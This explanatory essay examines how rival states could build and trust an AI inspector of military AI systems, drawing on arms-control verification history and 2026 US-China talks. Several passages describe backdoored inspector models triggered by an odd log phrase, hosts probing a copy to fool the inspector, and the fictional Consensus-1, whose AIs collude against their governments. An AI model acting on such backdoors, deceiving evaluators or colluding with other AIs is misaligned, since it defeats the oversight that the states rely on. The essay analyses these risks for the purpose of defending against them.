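# Jointly built AI inspectors of military systems and how rival states could trust them

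## What a jointly built AI inspector is and why it must itself be checked

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a state's military models, records or facilities to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. Two rival states can build one together and run it inside the facilities of the state being examined, called the host. The inspector releases only a verdict, which is a short conclusion from a list the two states agreed on in advance. The other state, called the inspecting side, relies on this verdict and, if all goes well, learns only whether the host complied. Alternatively, a neutral body could run the inspector, or each state could build its own and compare results.

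No working example of a jointly built AI inspector is known. The idea belongs to a young field that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls AI verification, which means checking whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. It also borrows from nuclear arms control, where engineers have spent decades working on instruments that measure a secret object in front of a rival.

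### States A and B

Suppose States A and B sign a treaty under which no military AI model may pass on a strike order without human approval. Both open their facilities to inspection, but in this example A is the host and B the inspecting side. Inside one of A's command facilities, a model takes in surveillance reports, proposes targets and drafts orders. The AI inspector reads the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. It also reads the logs of what went in, what came out and who approved it. It may then release one of three verdicts: "compliant", "not compliant" or, if the evidence supports neither, "no finding".

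Parts of this setting already exist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that already assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) reports a similar pledge, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

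CSET suggests a simpler inspection based on "verification zones", in which inspectors look only at the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force. That would suit a treaty that kept AI out of the firing circuit altogether. But A and B have allowed AI into the chain on condition that a person approves, so someone has to judge whether the approval was real. They must decide, for example, whether it counts if an officer cleared forty orders in a minute, and whether a target list is an order if drones act on it without further instructions. These decisions require reading and judgment, so the inspector is an AI model rather than a simple checklist program.

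### Why B wants to see everything and A cannot allow it

Older treaties could often rely on physical signals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable signal for AI. They judge that interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing by examining its internals, does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

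So B asks for extensive internal access, because logs or weights alone could mislead. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a trade-press summary of the same paper, sketches a command system whose logs and confirmations all look correct while its internal reasoning moves toward a pre-emptive strike. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model with identical weights can behave quite differently after someone changes its instructions, filters or the tools it can use.

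A has good reasons to refuse. Brundage and colleagues observe that a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards. Handing over the logs may be worse, since they would show what A's sensors can see, how fast its officers react and which targets it is considering. A may also use the same model for other work. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*, drawing on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe, that inspections are more likely to expose military weaknesses when a technology is used in many civilian and military systems, as general-purpose models are.

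The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and build a bargaining model around it. In their model, a deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the threatened loss. S is the surplus the deal creates over the punishment outcome, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

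Inspections raise τ, but they may also worsen the host's prospects in a war and improve the inspecting side's, which would give the inspecting side a reason to break the deal and use what it has learned. If τ cannot rise far enough without shifting the balance of power in this way, no deal is possible. An AI inspector is an attempt to raise τ without causing that shift.

The trade-off has affected real inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Iraq's suspicion was reasonable. According to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component,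 and both governments quietly accepted it.

### What a machine changes

A human inspector cannot forget what he saw, but Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that developers can write software that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, and that both sides can read every byte of its code beforehand.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models. Two parties agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. In the simplest case, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth, so each enters a figure and the model may answer only "first" or "second". A stronger, hypothetical version uses a model built directly into hardware. The parties use radiography to compare it with its blueprints and place it in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio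 signals. They wipe its memory by cutting the power, and they restrict its answers to a number from 1 to 10. With three verdicts instead of ten numbers, this would come close to what A and B need.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, because they depend on assumptions about the model and its surroundings, not on proofs. Harack's argument about code also does not fully carry over to models. Nuclear engineers use information barriers, equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States describes an arrangement in which the monitoring party sees no classified data but knows exactly how the equipment processes them. B can have all of the inspector's weights and still lack that knowledge, because a reader cannot tell from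 a list of billions of numbers what the model will do with an unfamiliar log.

### Authentication and certification

Arms-control engineers distinguish authentication from certification. Authentication is the inspecting side's assurance that the equipment is genuine and reports accurately. Certification is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe to admit and will not leak secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, consider either one fairly easy to achieve alone but both hard to achieve together. They add that the host demands total confidence in certification while the inspecting side settles for "appropriate" confidence in authentication, though either side can veto the design. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, stresses that both terms cover the whole system,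 not just the hardware. For A and B, the whole system means the model, the chips, the room and the people who carry things in and out.

The appropriate level of confidence is a political matter. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, rather than a seismologist's calculation.

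### One inspection, from building to erasure

Engineers from both states begin building the inspector by choosing a base model, training examples and a prompt. State A fears that State B's engineers will train it to smuggle out secrets or to lean towards "not compliant". State B fears a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal triggers it. For example, an odd phrase in a log could make the inspector always answer "compliant". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint development could let a rival insert such "verification backdoors" and feign compliance.

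Openness does not remove B's problem. MacArthur and colleagues want neither side to use "black boxes" or secret keys, which is sensible for certification. But a host with a full copy of the inspector can practise against it privately until it finds inputs that pass, and Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about open models. Harack similarly argues that a host that knows the tests in advance can "teach to the test", so the inspecting side may need to keep some of them secret. A wants to see everything that enters its facility, while B wants to keep part of it secret from A. This conflict is probably harder to resolve for AI than for radiation detectors.

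The two sides may disagree over who should handle the machine last during installation, because A, the host, fears that B will add a transmitter, and B fears that A will install a doctored copy of the inspector. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical copies, after which the inspecting side picks one at random for use and another to take home and test. A's chance of getting an altered copy into use undetected depends on how many copies B tests. Suppose there are ten and A has secretly altered five. If B tests only one, the chance that it uses an altered copy and tests a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, about 28 per cent. If B tests all nine unused copies, A's best plan is to alter a single copy, which has a one in ten chance of being the one B uses. Both figures assume that testing always exposes an altered copy. That assumption is generous for chips but reasonable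 for the weights file, since each side can compute a short fingerprint of the file and compare results.

Next, A gives the inspector access to the model and the logs. A is most exposed at this point, because everything worth stealing is now inside a machine that its rival helped to build. B worries that A has shown too little or the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can approve one well-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the same organisation. A could cause this on purpose by presenting an obedient model for inspection and using another in operation. A cryptographic commitment helps to detect substituted files. A publishes a fingerprint of the model and logs while they are in service, and the inspector later checks that it has received the same files, though this cannot show that A committed to everything it runs.

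When the inspector gives its judgment, A fears a false accusation and any sanctions or counter-measures the treaty attaches to it, while B fears a rigged pass or an honest mistake with the same effect. To know how often the inspector errs, both states need ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a judgment. Ground truth may exist for a past strike order, because an officer either approved it or did not, and staged trials can supply cases where everyone knows the answer. It is much harder to establish whether the model would send an order by itself in some future crisis. If the states disagree about what approval means, they have no agreed ground truth for scoring the inspector.

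Even the release of the verdict causes distrust, although only one of three phrases leaves the building. A fears that the timing or form of the message carries extra information, and wants to examine it first. B fears that A will alter or delay it. Keeping the verdict short protects A, but it hurts both sides once they disagree. If the verdict is "not compliant", A cannot rebut reasons it has never seen, and B cannot show its allies any evidence. Daley notes that no protocol, however well specified, can decide who should adjudicate ambiguous evidence.

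Finally, the operators erase the inspector's memory. A wants the erasure to be thorough and would prefer that the hardware never leave the site. This is a problem for B, because erasure destroys the only evidence that could later show that the verdict was wrong or that A had tampered with the machine. The states could keep a sealed copy under joint guard, but it would contain A's secrets, and B would have strong reason to want it opened.

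### Four questions

These fears fall into four groups. The planted trigger and the altered chip concern hidden behaviour, or whether the inspector does anything that its builders did not both agree to. A's worries about transmitters, message timing and leftover memory concern leakage, meaning how much B could learn beyond the verdict. False accusations and undeserved passes concern biased judgment, which can arise without sabotage, for instance from training examples that reflect one country's idea of proper command. The disputes over last possession, secret tests and sealed copies concern control, which covers who holds the inspector's weights, who may change them, and who can stop an inspection.

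A good answer to one question can leave the others open. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a newer proposal for running a model inside a protected part of a processor, requires confidentiality and tamper-resistant evidence of the computation. Such evidence could satisfy B that the agreed model ran on the agreed files, but it would not show whether the model judges fairly.

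### The regress of verifiers

Suppose B distrusts the inspector and brings a second program to test it. A then has to ask what information the second program might take out, and B has to ask whether the underlying computer reports results accurately. A third tool to check that computer raises the same questions. Using another AI model as the checker makes the problem harder, since its weights are as hard to read as the inspector's.

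*If You Can't Trust Then Verify*, a plain-language account of one verification scheme, notes that nobody has an accepted method for proving an electronic system free of hidden functions, so checking hardware has no natural stopping point. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore try to do without any processor that both sides must trust. In their design, each side trusts its own machines and a passive glass splitter, which divides the light on the outgoing fibre. The host's computer receives the same signal as its rival's and can confirm that only the expected fingerprints leave the building.

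A practical scheme has to rest on things each side can check with its own equipment and people. A and B can do this for some of what they need. A can watch every signal that leaves on the fibre, and B can confirm that the inspector's weights match the jointly approved file. But neither has a comparable way to check the judgment inside those weights. Each state can run private tests on its own copy, and a long run of good results should count as some evidence, but a backdoor with a trigger known only to the other side could escape every test. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the model has already been vetted for backdoors before it enters the sealed environment, but that vetting is most of the work A and B have to do.

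## The proposals and the state of US–Chinese diplomacy

Few people have proposed that rival states jointly build the inspecting AI itself. In most similar-sounding proposals, the two sides would share something else, such as an office, a room or a piece of equipment, and AI would be a tool or play no part. The difference matters because States A and B could overrule a shared office's staff or send them home, whereas a shared model would expose both states to whatever anyone had managed to train into it.

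### Early versions of the idea

An AI go-between is attractive because people might be able to check it more thoroughly than they can check each other. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI could be more transparent than humans, and that parties could verify to one another that a system works in a particular way. But he also noted that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and gets advice that suits OpenAI, has good reason to doubt it.

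Part of Shulman's answer is that separately built systems should agree if they are honest. He expects an honest model made by American conservatives to give vaccine sceptics much the same answers as any other honest model. Under this approach, A and B would each build their own inspector instead of a joint one. This should work well for checking whether an officer approved an order, which a log would show. It would work less well for judging whether forty approvals in a minute amount to human control, because two honest models could interpret the treaty differently.

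Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered a much more powerful institution in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AI-run institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. Such an institution would be an enforcer, with powers an inspector wouldn't need. A and B could switch off an inspector that performed badly, whereas a mistake in a self-defending institution might be permanent.

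The best-known AI designed jointly by two rivals is the fictional Consensus-1, from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one ending, the United States and China settle their arms race by treaty, and their AI systems design Consensus-1 as a common successor to enforce it. Both systems already have goals that their makers never intended. Consensus-1 serves the bargain between the two AIs, so neither government gets the agreement it thought it had signed.

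This story contains a failure that A and B could easily miss, though a story is not evidence. Suppose both governments used AI to write the inspector's training examples and to test it, and both AIs had the same fault. Neither government would be likely to find it, because each would be looking for sabotage by the other rather than a flaw that harmed them both.

### Plan A and the missing judge

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, Plan A sets out what governments should do. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, most of Plan A's detail concerns monitoring and deterrence. Governments would see nearly all AI computing by tapping optical cables and reading the traffic as plain text. The United States and China could each destroy the other's computing capacity, with the understanding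 that the other would respond in kind. Officials, not a joint AI, would decide what the evidence means.

The scenario describes how this might go in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for a model to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem with it. American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban, because the safety case for a model depends on studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning would gain new abilities afterwards. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

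Everyone in this dispute has the same facts. The critique objects that the deal contains no procedure for deciding what to do next. It argues that states sign agreements largely to get something more predictable than a contest of strength, and gives dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization as an example. A member of the scenario's team replied that they had debated how much structure to add, and that open research plus mutual vulnerability would still improve on the status quo. That may well be true, but the deal would still lack a procedure if the two states added a jointly built inspector. The inspector could have reported to both presidents what the Chinese model did, but it could not have determined how much risk they should accept unless they had settled that when they wrote its list of verdicts.

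The critic also compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. The equivalent alarm for AI would come from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". This is probably the best argument in the exchange for building an AI inspector, since a verdict that both sides had agreed to accept could serve as the alarm. But a single false verdict of "not compliant" could then be disastrous, because each state can cripple the other's economy.

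Another complaint is that Plan A guarantees little privacy to people outside the two governments. It would let consumers use some AI without the provider storing their prompts, but according to the critique, this would be fully guaranteed on no more than 100,000 chips (counted in Nvidia H100s), while up to 100 billion would carry no such guarantee. A commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with these privacy rules when the two governments could agree to the same plan without them. The same question applies to a jointly built inspector. The two governments will protect their own secrets when they design it, but the companies and soldiers whose records it reads will have no say in its design.

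### A joint office that counts chips

Daley proposes a joint institution with a much narrower job. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing, and may carry it out only under monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it would ask for managed access to the site. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

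Most of this is accounting, so an office could do it. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, which gives the staff physical things to count. A and B's treaty on strike orders gives them nothing similar to count, because the forbidden act might be a single message on an ordinary server. Even for training, Daley treats computing as a temporary proxy, because developers can now add capabilities without a new training run by letting a model reason for longer.

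Daley also concludes that a technically stronger AI monitor can make such an arrangement harder to agree on. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at inferring other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state expects this and shares less data. Its rival then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state even more nervous.

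His remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitors should be able to separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state. An AI inspector that can give only three verdicts is a very strict form of filterability, but A would have to admit a far more capable reader than a chip-counting office would need.

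Daley's bargain also depends on who is ahead. A state that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to give its rival early warning. Plan A's defender conceded that the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and doubts that China would see such a gap as fatal. If neither government thinks it is losing, neither may want inspections enough to reveal secrets for them.

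### Human inspectors with full access

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that a slowdown need not wait for leak-proof technology. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They want the United States and China to place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The inspectors could also question employees and physically examine the hardware. Choussat and Khoja think this access would be simple to set up because companies already record much of what their staff do. They expect it to expose even fairly subtle violations, such as letting AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

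They accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that these secrets already escape when employees change jobs or post breakthroughs on the company's chat system, and that states can steal the rest through bribery and hacking. This is a reasonable argument about AI companies but a poor one about a military command centre, because B could use what it read in A's logs to fight a war against A the following month. Choussat and Khoja point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but neither government let those inspectors read its war plans.

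Under their proposal, inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or "trusted external AIs", to search the mass of company data for possible violations. The AI would then select most of what the inspectors saw. The host could train its own AI to overlook violations. Somebody would have to build an external AI and persuade both governments to trust it, which is the problem A and B started with.

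The problem is milder here, because people can also read some of the files that the AI did not flag. If one file in a hundred contained a breach, a random sample of 300 would include at least one breach about 95 per cent of the time. That would be a good check on a company that routinely broke the rules. But if A's system had sent one unapproved strike order among 100,000, the same sample would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The inspectors would still depend almost entirely on the AI to find rare breaches.

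### The sabotage objection

The main objection to a jointly built inspector remains that one side could plant a backdoor in it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns of this risk and suggests that the two sides develop the tool in the open, with public source code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This is a strong safeguard for ordinary software, because a hidden flaw would have to escape many experts seeking the reward. It is weaker for an AI model, because outsiders could not read the weights as they read source code, and some of the training examples would probably come from military records that neither state will publish. The host state could also use a public copy to practise deceiving the inspector.

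The paper also argues for building together despite the risk, because taking part should make each side more willing to trust the result. The benefit should be greater if cooperation starts at the lowest level possible, with the hardware and basic procedures that everything else depends on. This seems right, since engineers from B who helped choose the processor will know far more about it than engineers who receive a finished box. But working this closely could also teach them about weaknesses in A's own hardware, which the paper lists as a separate risk.

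A and B could also share less. They could agree on the treaty's definitions, the test cases and the list of verdicts, and then train their inspectors separately. Neither would have access to the other's weights during training, but the two inspectors might disagree. Or they could share only parts simple enough for both to check, such as the glass splitter in the design by Cankaya and colleagues. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Unlike large AI models, early versions of these devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

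*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is fairly optimistic about verification, ranking it and shared protocols as easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure or evaluations. An AI inspector's work is only partly verification, which the paper describes as mostly confirming an existing claim, while evaluation uncovers new information. Checking that A's model matches its published fingerprint is verification. Deciding whether an officer's approval was real is much closer to evaluation, so the paper's optimism does not necessarily apply to it.

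The objection is therefore strongest against joint training and fairly weak against joint work on definitions, test cases and cables, which could begin without a treaty. Daley suggests short cycles of testing, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, in which specialists measure what a candidate system detects and what it leaks. He wants them to agree on the threats in advance and have others replicate the results, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical doubt each time a deal is close. The two countries have researchers who could do this, since American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries.

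### Where the two governments stand

Official talks have not reached any of these proposals. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons followed that November. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. A joint inspector would probably take years to build, and its staff and budget would have to last through several such changes.

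Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Edelman said on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks were a product of mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in the United States in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)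 reported that the next exchange would take place by November.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) found no verification or enforcement in either measure. It classed them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such steps can prevent misunderstandings, but they rely on each government to report its own accidents, whereas an inspector is meant for cases where a government would prefer not to report them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not yet specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

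The most relevant agenda item for A and B is a modest exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November speech in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to do this. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotation fits the other accounts. Shared test methods are one of the first things the builders of a joint inspector would need.

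Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An inspector trained on one rule would give wrong verdicts under the other, because the first would require a person to take part in every strike order, while the second would let a general approve a campaign and leave a model to choose hundreds of targets.

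China has not published either version. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The only public evidence for it is therefore one American official's description in a television interview. VOA also quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who warned that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person would then be involved only in pressing the button.

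US chip policy is moving away from the sharing that joint hardware would require. The Straits Times reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A and B would need to choose a processor that both could buy, take apart and test, but Washington is trying to keep its best chips from China.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade channel. It is unclear what that round settled, if anything. Finance and trade officials can agree to exchange testing methods, but opening a command centre to inspectors would require the consent of the armed forces. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that, as of 28 November,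 neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. The governments also had yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

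## The record of nuclear measuring instruments built by two sides

The closest precedent for a jointly built AI inspector is a plutonium-measuring machine at a weapons laboratory in Sarov, Russia. Experts from Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drafted its initial design, and Russian engineers built it and demonstrated it in 2009. It was meant to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium while keeping everything else about the contents secret.

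Engineers in several countries have developed similar instruments since the 1990s. Several of these instruments have worked in the laboratory, but none has been tested against a real attempt to cheat. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party.

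### How an information barrier works

Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector records the energy of every ray that reaches it, and the counts build up into a spectrum, a chart with a peak at each characteristic energy. A computer can use the sizes of the peaks to work out how much plutonium-240 the sample contains for each gram of plutonium-239. In Russian and American weapons this ratio is no higher than 0.1, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The exact ratio may be secret, and so may other information that an expert could read from the spectrum.

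An information barrier keeps the spectrum inside a shielded enclosure. Suppose the peaks give a ratio of 0.07. A computer in the enclosure compares this with the agreed limit of 0.1 and outputs only "yes". A data barrier, which lets only unclassified signals through, passes the "yes" to a display outside, where a green light comes on. The operators then cut the power, after which the machine should retain nothing secret. A ratio of 0.09 would also produce a green light, and 0.11 would produce a red one.

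The machine also counts neutrons to find the mass. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so a detector that counts neutrons arriving together can estimate how much plutonium-240 is present. If it finds 200 grams and the gamma rays gave a ratio of 0.07, there must also be 200 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 2,860 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of roughly 3 kilograms. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the inspector sees only another green light.

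The inspector also has to believe that plutonium, not a hidden switch, turned on the instrument's light. MacArthur and colleagues admit that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well is just as good at keeping the inspector from anything that could confirm the host's declaration.

### The demonstration of 2000

At the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration in 2000, American engineers tried to persuade a Russian delegation that one machine could satisfy both sides. The machine checked six properties, including whether an object contained more than 500 grams of plutonium and whether the plutonium dated from before 1997. The engineers first measured two unclassified plutonium sources in an open mode to show the Russians that the system worked. They then measured a real nuclear weapon component in a secure mode.

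Next, the Russians chose one of the unclassified sources, and the engineers measured it again in secure mode to show that the answers stayed the same. The engineers also showed that the machine shut itself down if someone tried to breach the barrier. The Russians could examine the equipment closely only after the engineers switched it off.

This was good evidence that a host could protect its secrets in front of a rival, but much weaker evidence that the rival could trust what the lights showed. MacArthur and colleagues class the machine as "host-driven", because the Americans designed and built it and the other side could only check it afterwards. A dishonest host could have written software that measured the unclassified sources correctly and showed green for anything else. State B would face the same difficulty with an AI inspector, which might behave well on practice logs and differently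 on A's real ones.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. The two countries wanted to place plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring, although some of it was still in classified forms. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recounts that the group first looked for an instrument that could measure without restrictions because it could not detect secrets. They found none, so they used existing measurement methods behind an information barrier.

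The group also simplified what the IAEA had to verify. It considered having the agency confirm that each object was a warhead or a particular part of one, but decided to accept classified forms of plutonium and uranium without establishing what they had been. It informally agreed that cheating would matter if about 1 per cent of the monitored stock was lost, since a loss of that size could signal a strategic change, and it planned its samples around that figure. A and B would struggle to agree on such a threshold for strike orders, since a single unapproved order could start a war.

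The machine at Sarov, known as the AVNG, came out of this work. Smith and Macarthur (2019) record in *AVNG* that the United States paid for it and VNIIEF, the Sarov laboratory, built it. The Russian design relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American designs had, and it enclosed the detectors in essentially a shielded room instead of the shielded boxes the Americans had used.

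The AVNG reported whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the isotope ratio was below 0.1. According to *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010), the Americans' main check was to insist on joint measurements of plutonium whose properties were already known. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Hauck and colleagues) describes four sealed cans that Russian laboratories prepared for testing the machine. The cans' certified contents determine the correct answers.

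| Plutonium in the can (kg) | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | More than 2 kg? | Ratio below 0.1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.994 | 0.072 | No | Yes |
| 3.477 | 0.072 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.254 | No | No |
| 2.006 | 0.107 | Yes | No |

The cans cover every combination of answers about mass and ratio, and the last one is very close to both limits. They were a demanding test of the machine's accuracy but a weaker protection against sabotage. A Russian plant made the plutonium and Russian institutes analysed and certified it, so the Americans depended on their hosts for the right answers. A doctored machine could also have measured the cans correctly and given false results later. Luke himself calls the joint measurements less than ideal.

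A better test would use a can whose contents the host could not identify, but MacArthur and colleagues could hardly imagine how to get one into the machine. This kind of test would be easier with an AI inspector. B's engineers could write thousands of fictitious command logs with little effort and use a cryptographic commitment to keep the correct answers fixed and hidden from A until the test was over. But even thousands of logs would leave out most of what might happen in a command centre, whereas four cans were enough to try every combination of answers about two numbers.

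The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement, but a separate deal on plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. Neither the Bush nor the Putin administration gave it enough support. In Shea's words, the new administrations decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

The working group's final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, which was probably too generous. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that Shea later named the authentication of instruments as an unresolved issue. Nobody had worked out how one party could authenticate an instrument without making the others doubt it.

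Russian and American experts continued work on the AVNG after the initiative ended. They met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but staff turnover caused delays. About eight years passed between the publication of the design requirements and the demonstration. Luke thought this was much too long, but he concluded that adversaries can design an instrument together if they work hard at it.

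MacArthur and colleagues, however, think the project explored some of the issues of joint development but was not a true example of it. In true joint development, they say, both sides would have helped build the machine and each would have ended up with an identical copy. Their description seems closer to what happened, since the Russians built the machine. The AVNG is therefore better evidence that rivals can agree on a design than that they can trust the finished product.

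### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began developing their own information barrier in 2007. Although the two governments were friendly, they could not discuss weapon data that might help someone build a bomb, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping it acquire them. The UK government says the team avoided this problem at first by designing the instrument around cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in that both sides could discuss freely.

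They later adapted it to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that they tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. A and B could similarly build their inspector around invented records from an imaginary army, but they would still need to find out whether it worked on real ones.

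The team wrote the software twice to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a language that people can read fairly easily. But a program called a compiler must translate Ada into instructions for the chip, and a saboteur could tamper with the compiler. The other version was in assembly code, which is slower to read but much closer to what the chip does. Developers of an AI inspector have no such choice, because training produces its weights directly, with no readable version to compare them with.

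Norway and the United Kingdom describe the result as a research tool that would be hard to use in practice. A rehearsal in 2010 showed one reason, which a better information barrier would not have fixed. Norwegian experts played inspectors at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain, while the British hosts withheld building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not work out how to stop the host from faking a measurement, and they left unsure how the operations described to them fitted into dismantling a warhead.

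### Random selection

The British hosts insisted on supplying and operating the equipment in that rehearsal, but the UK government (2012) reports that they agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. MacArthur and colleagues base their proposal for joint instruments on the same compromise. The host can examine every machine before use but can't decide which one the inspectors will rely on.

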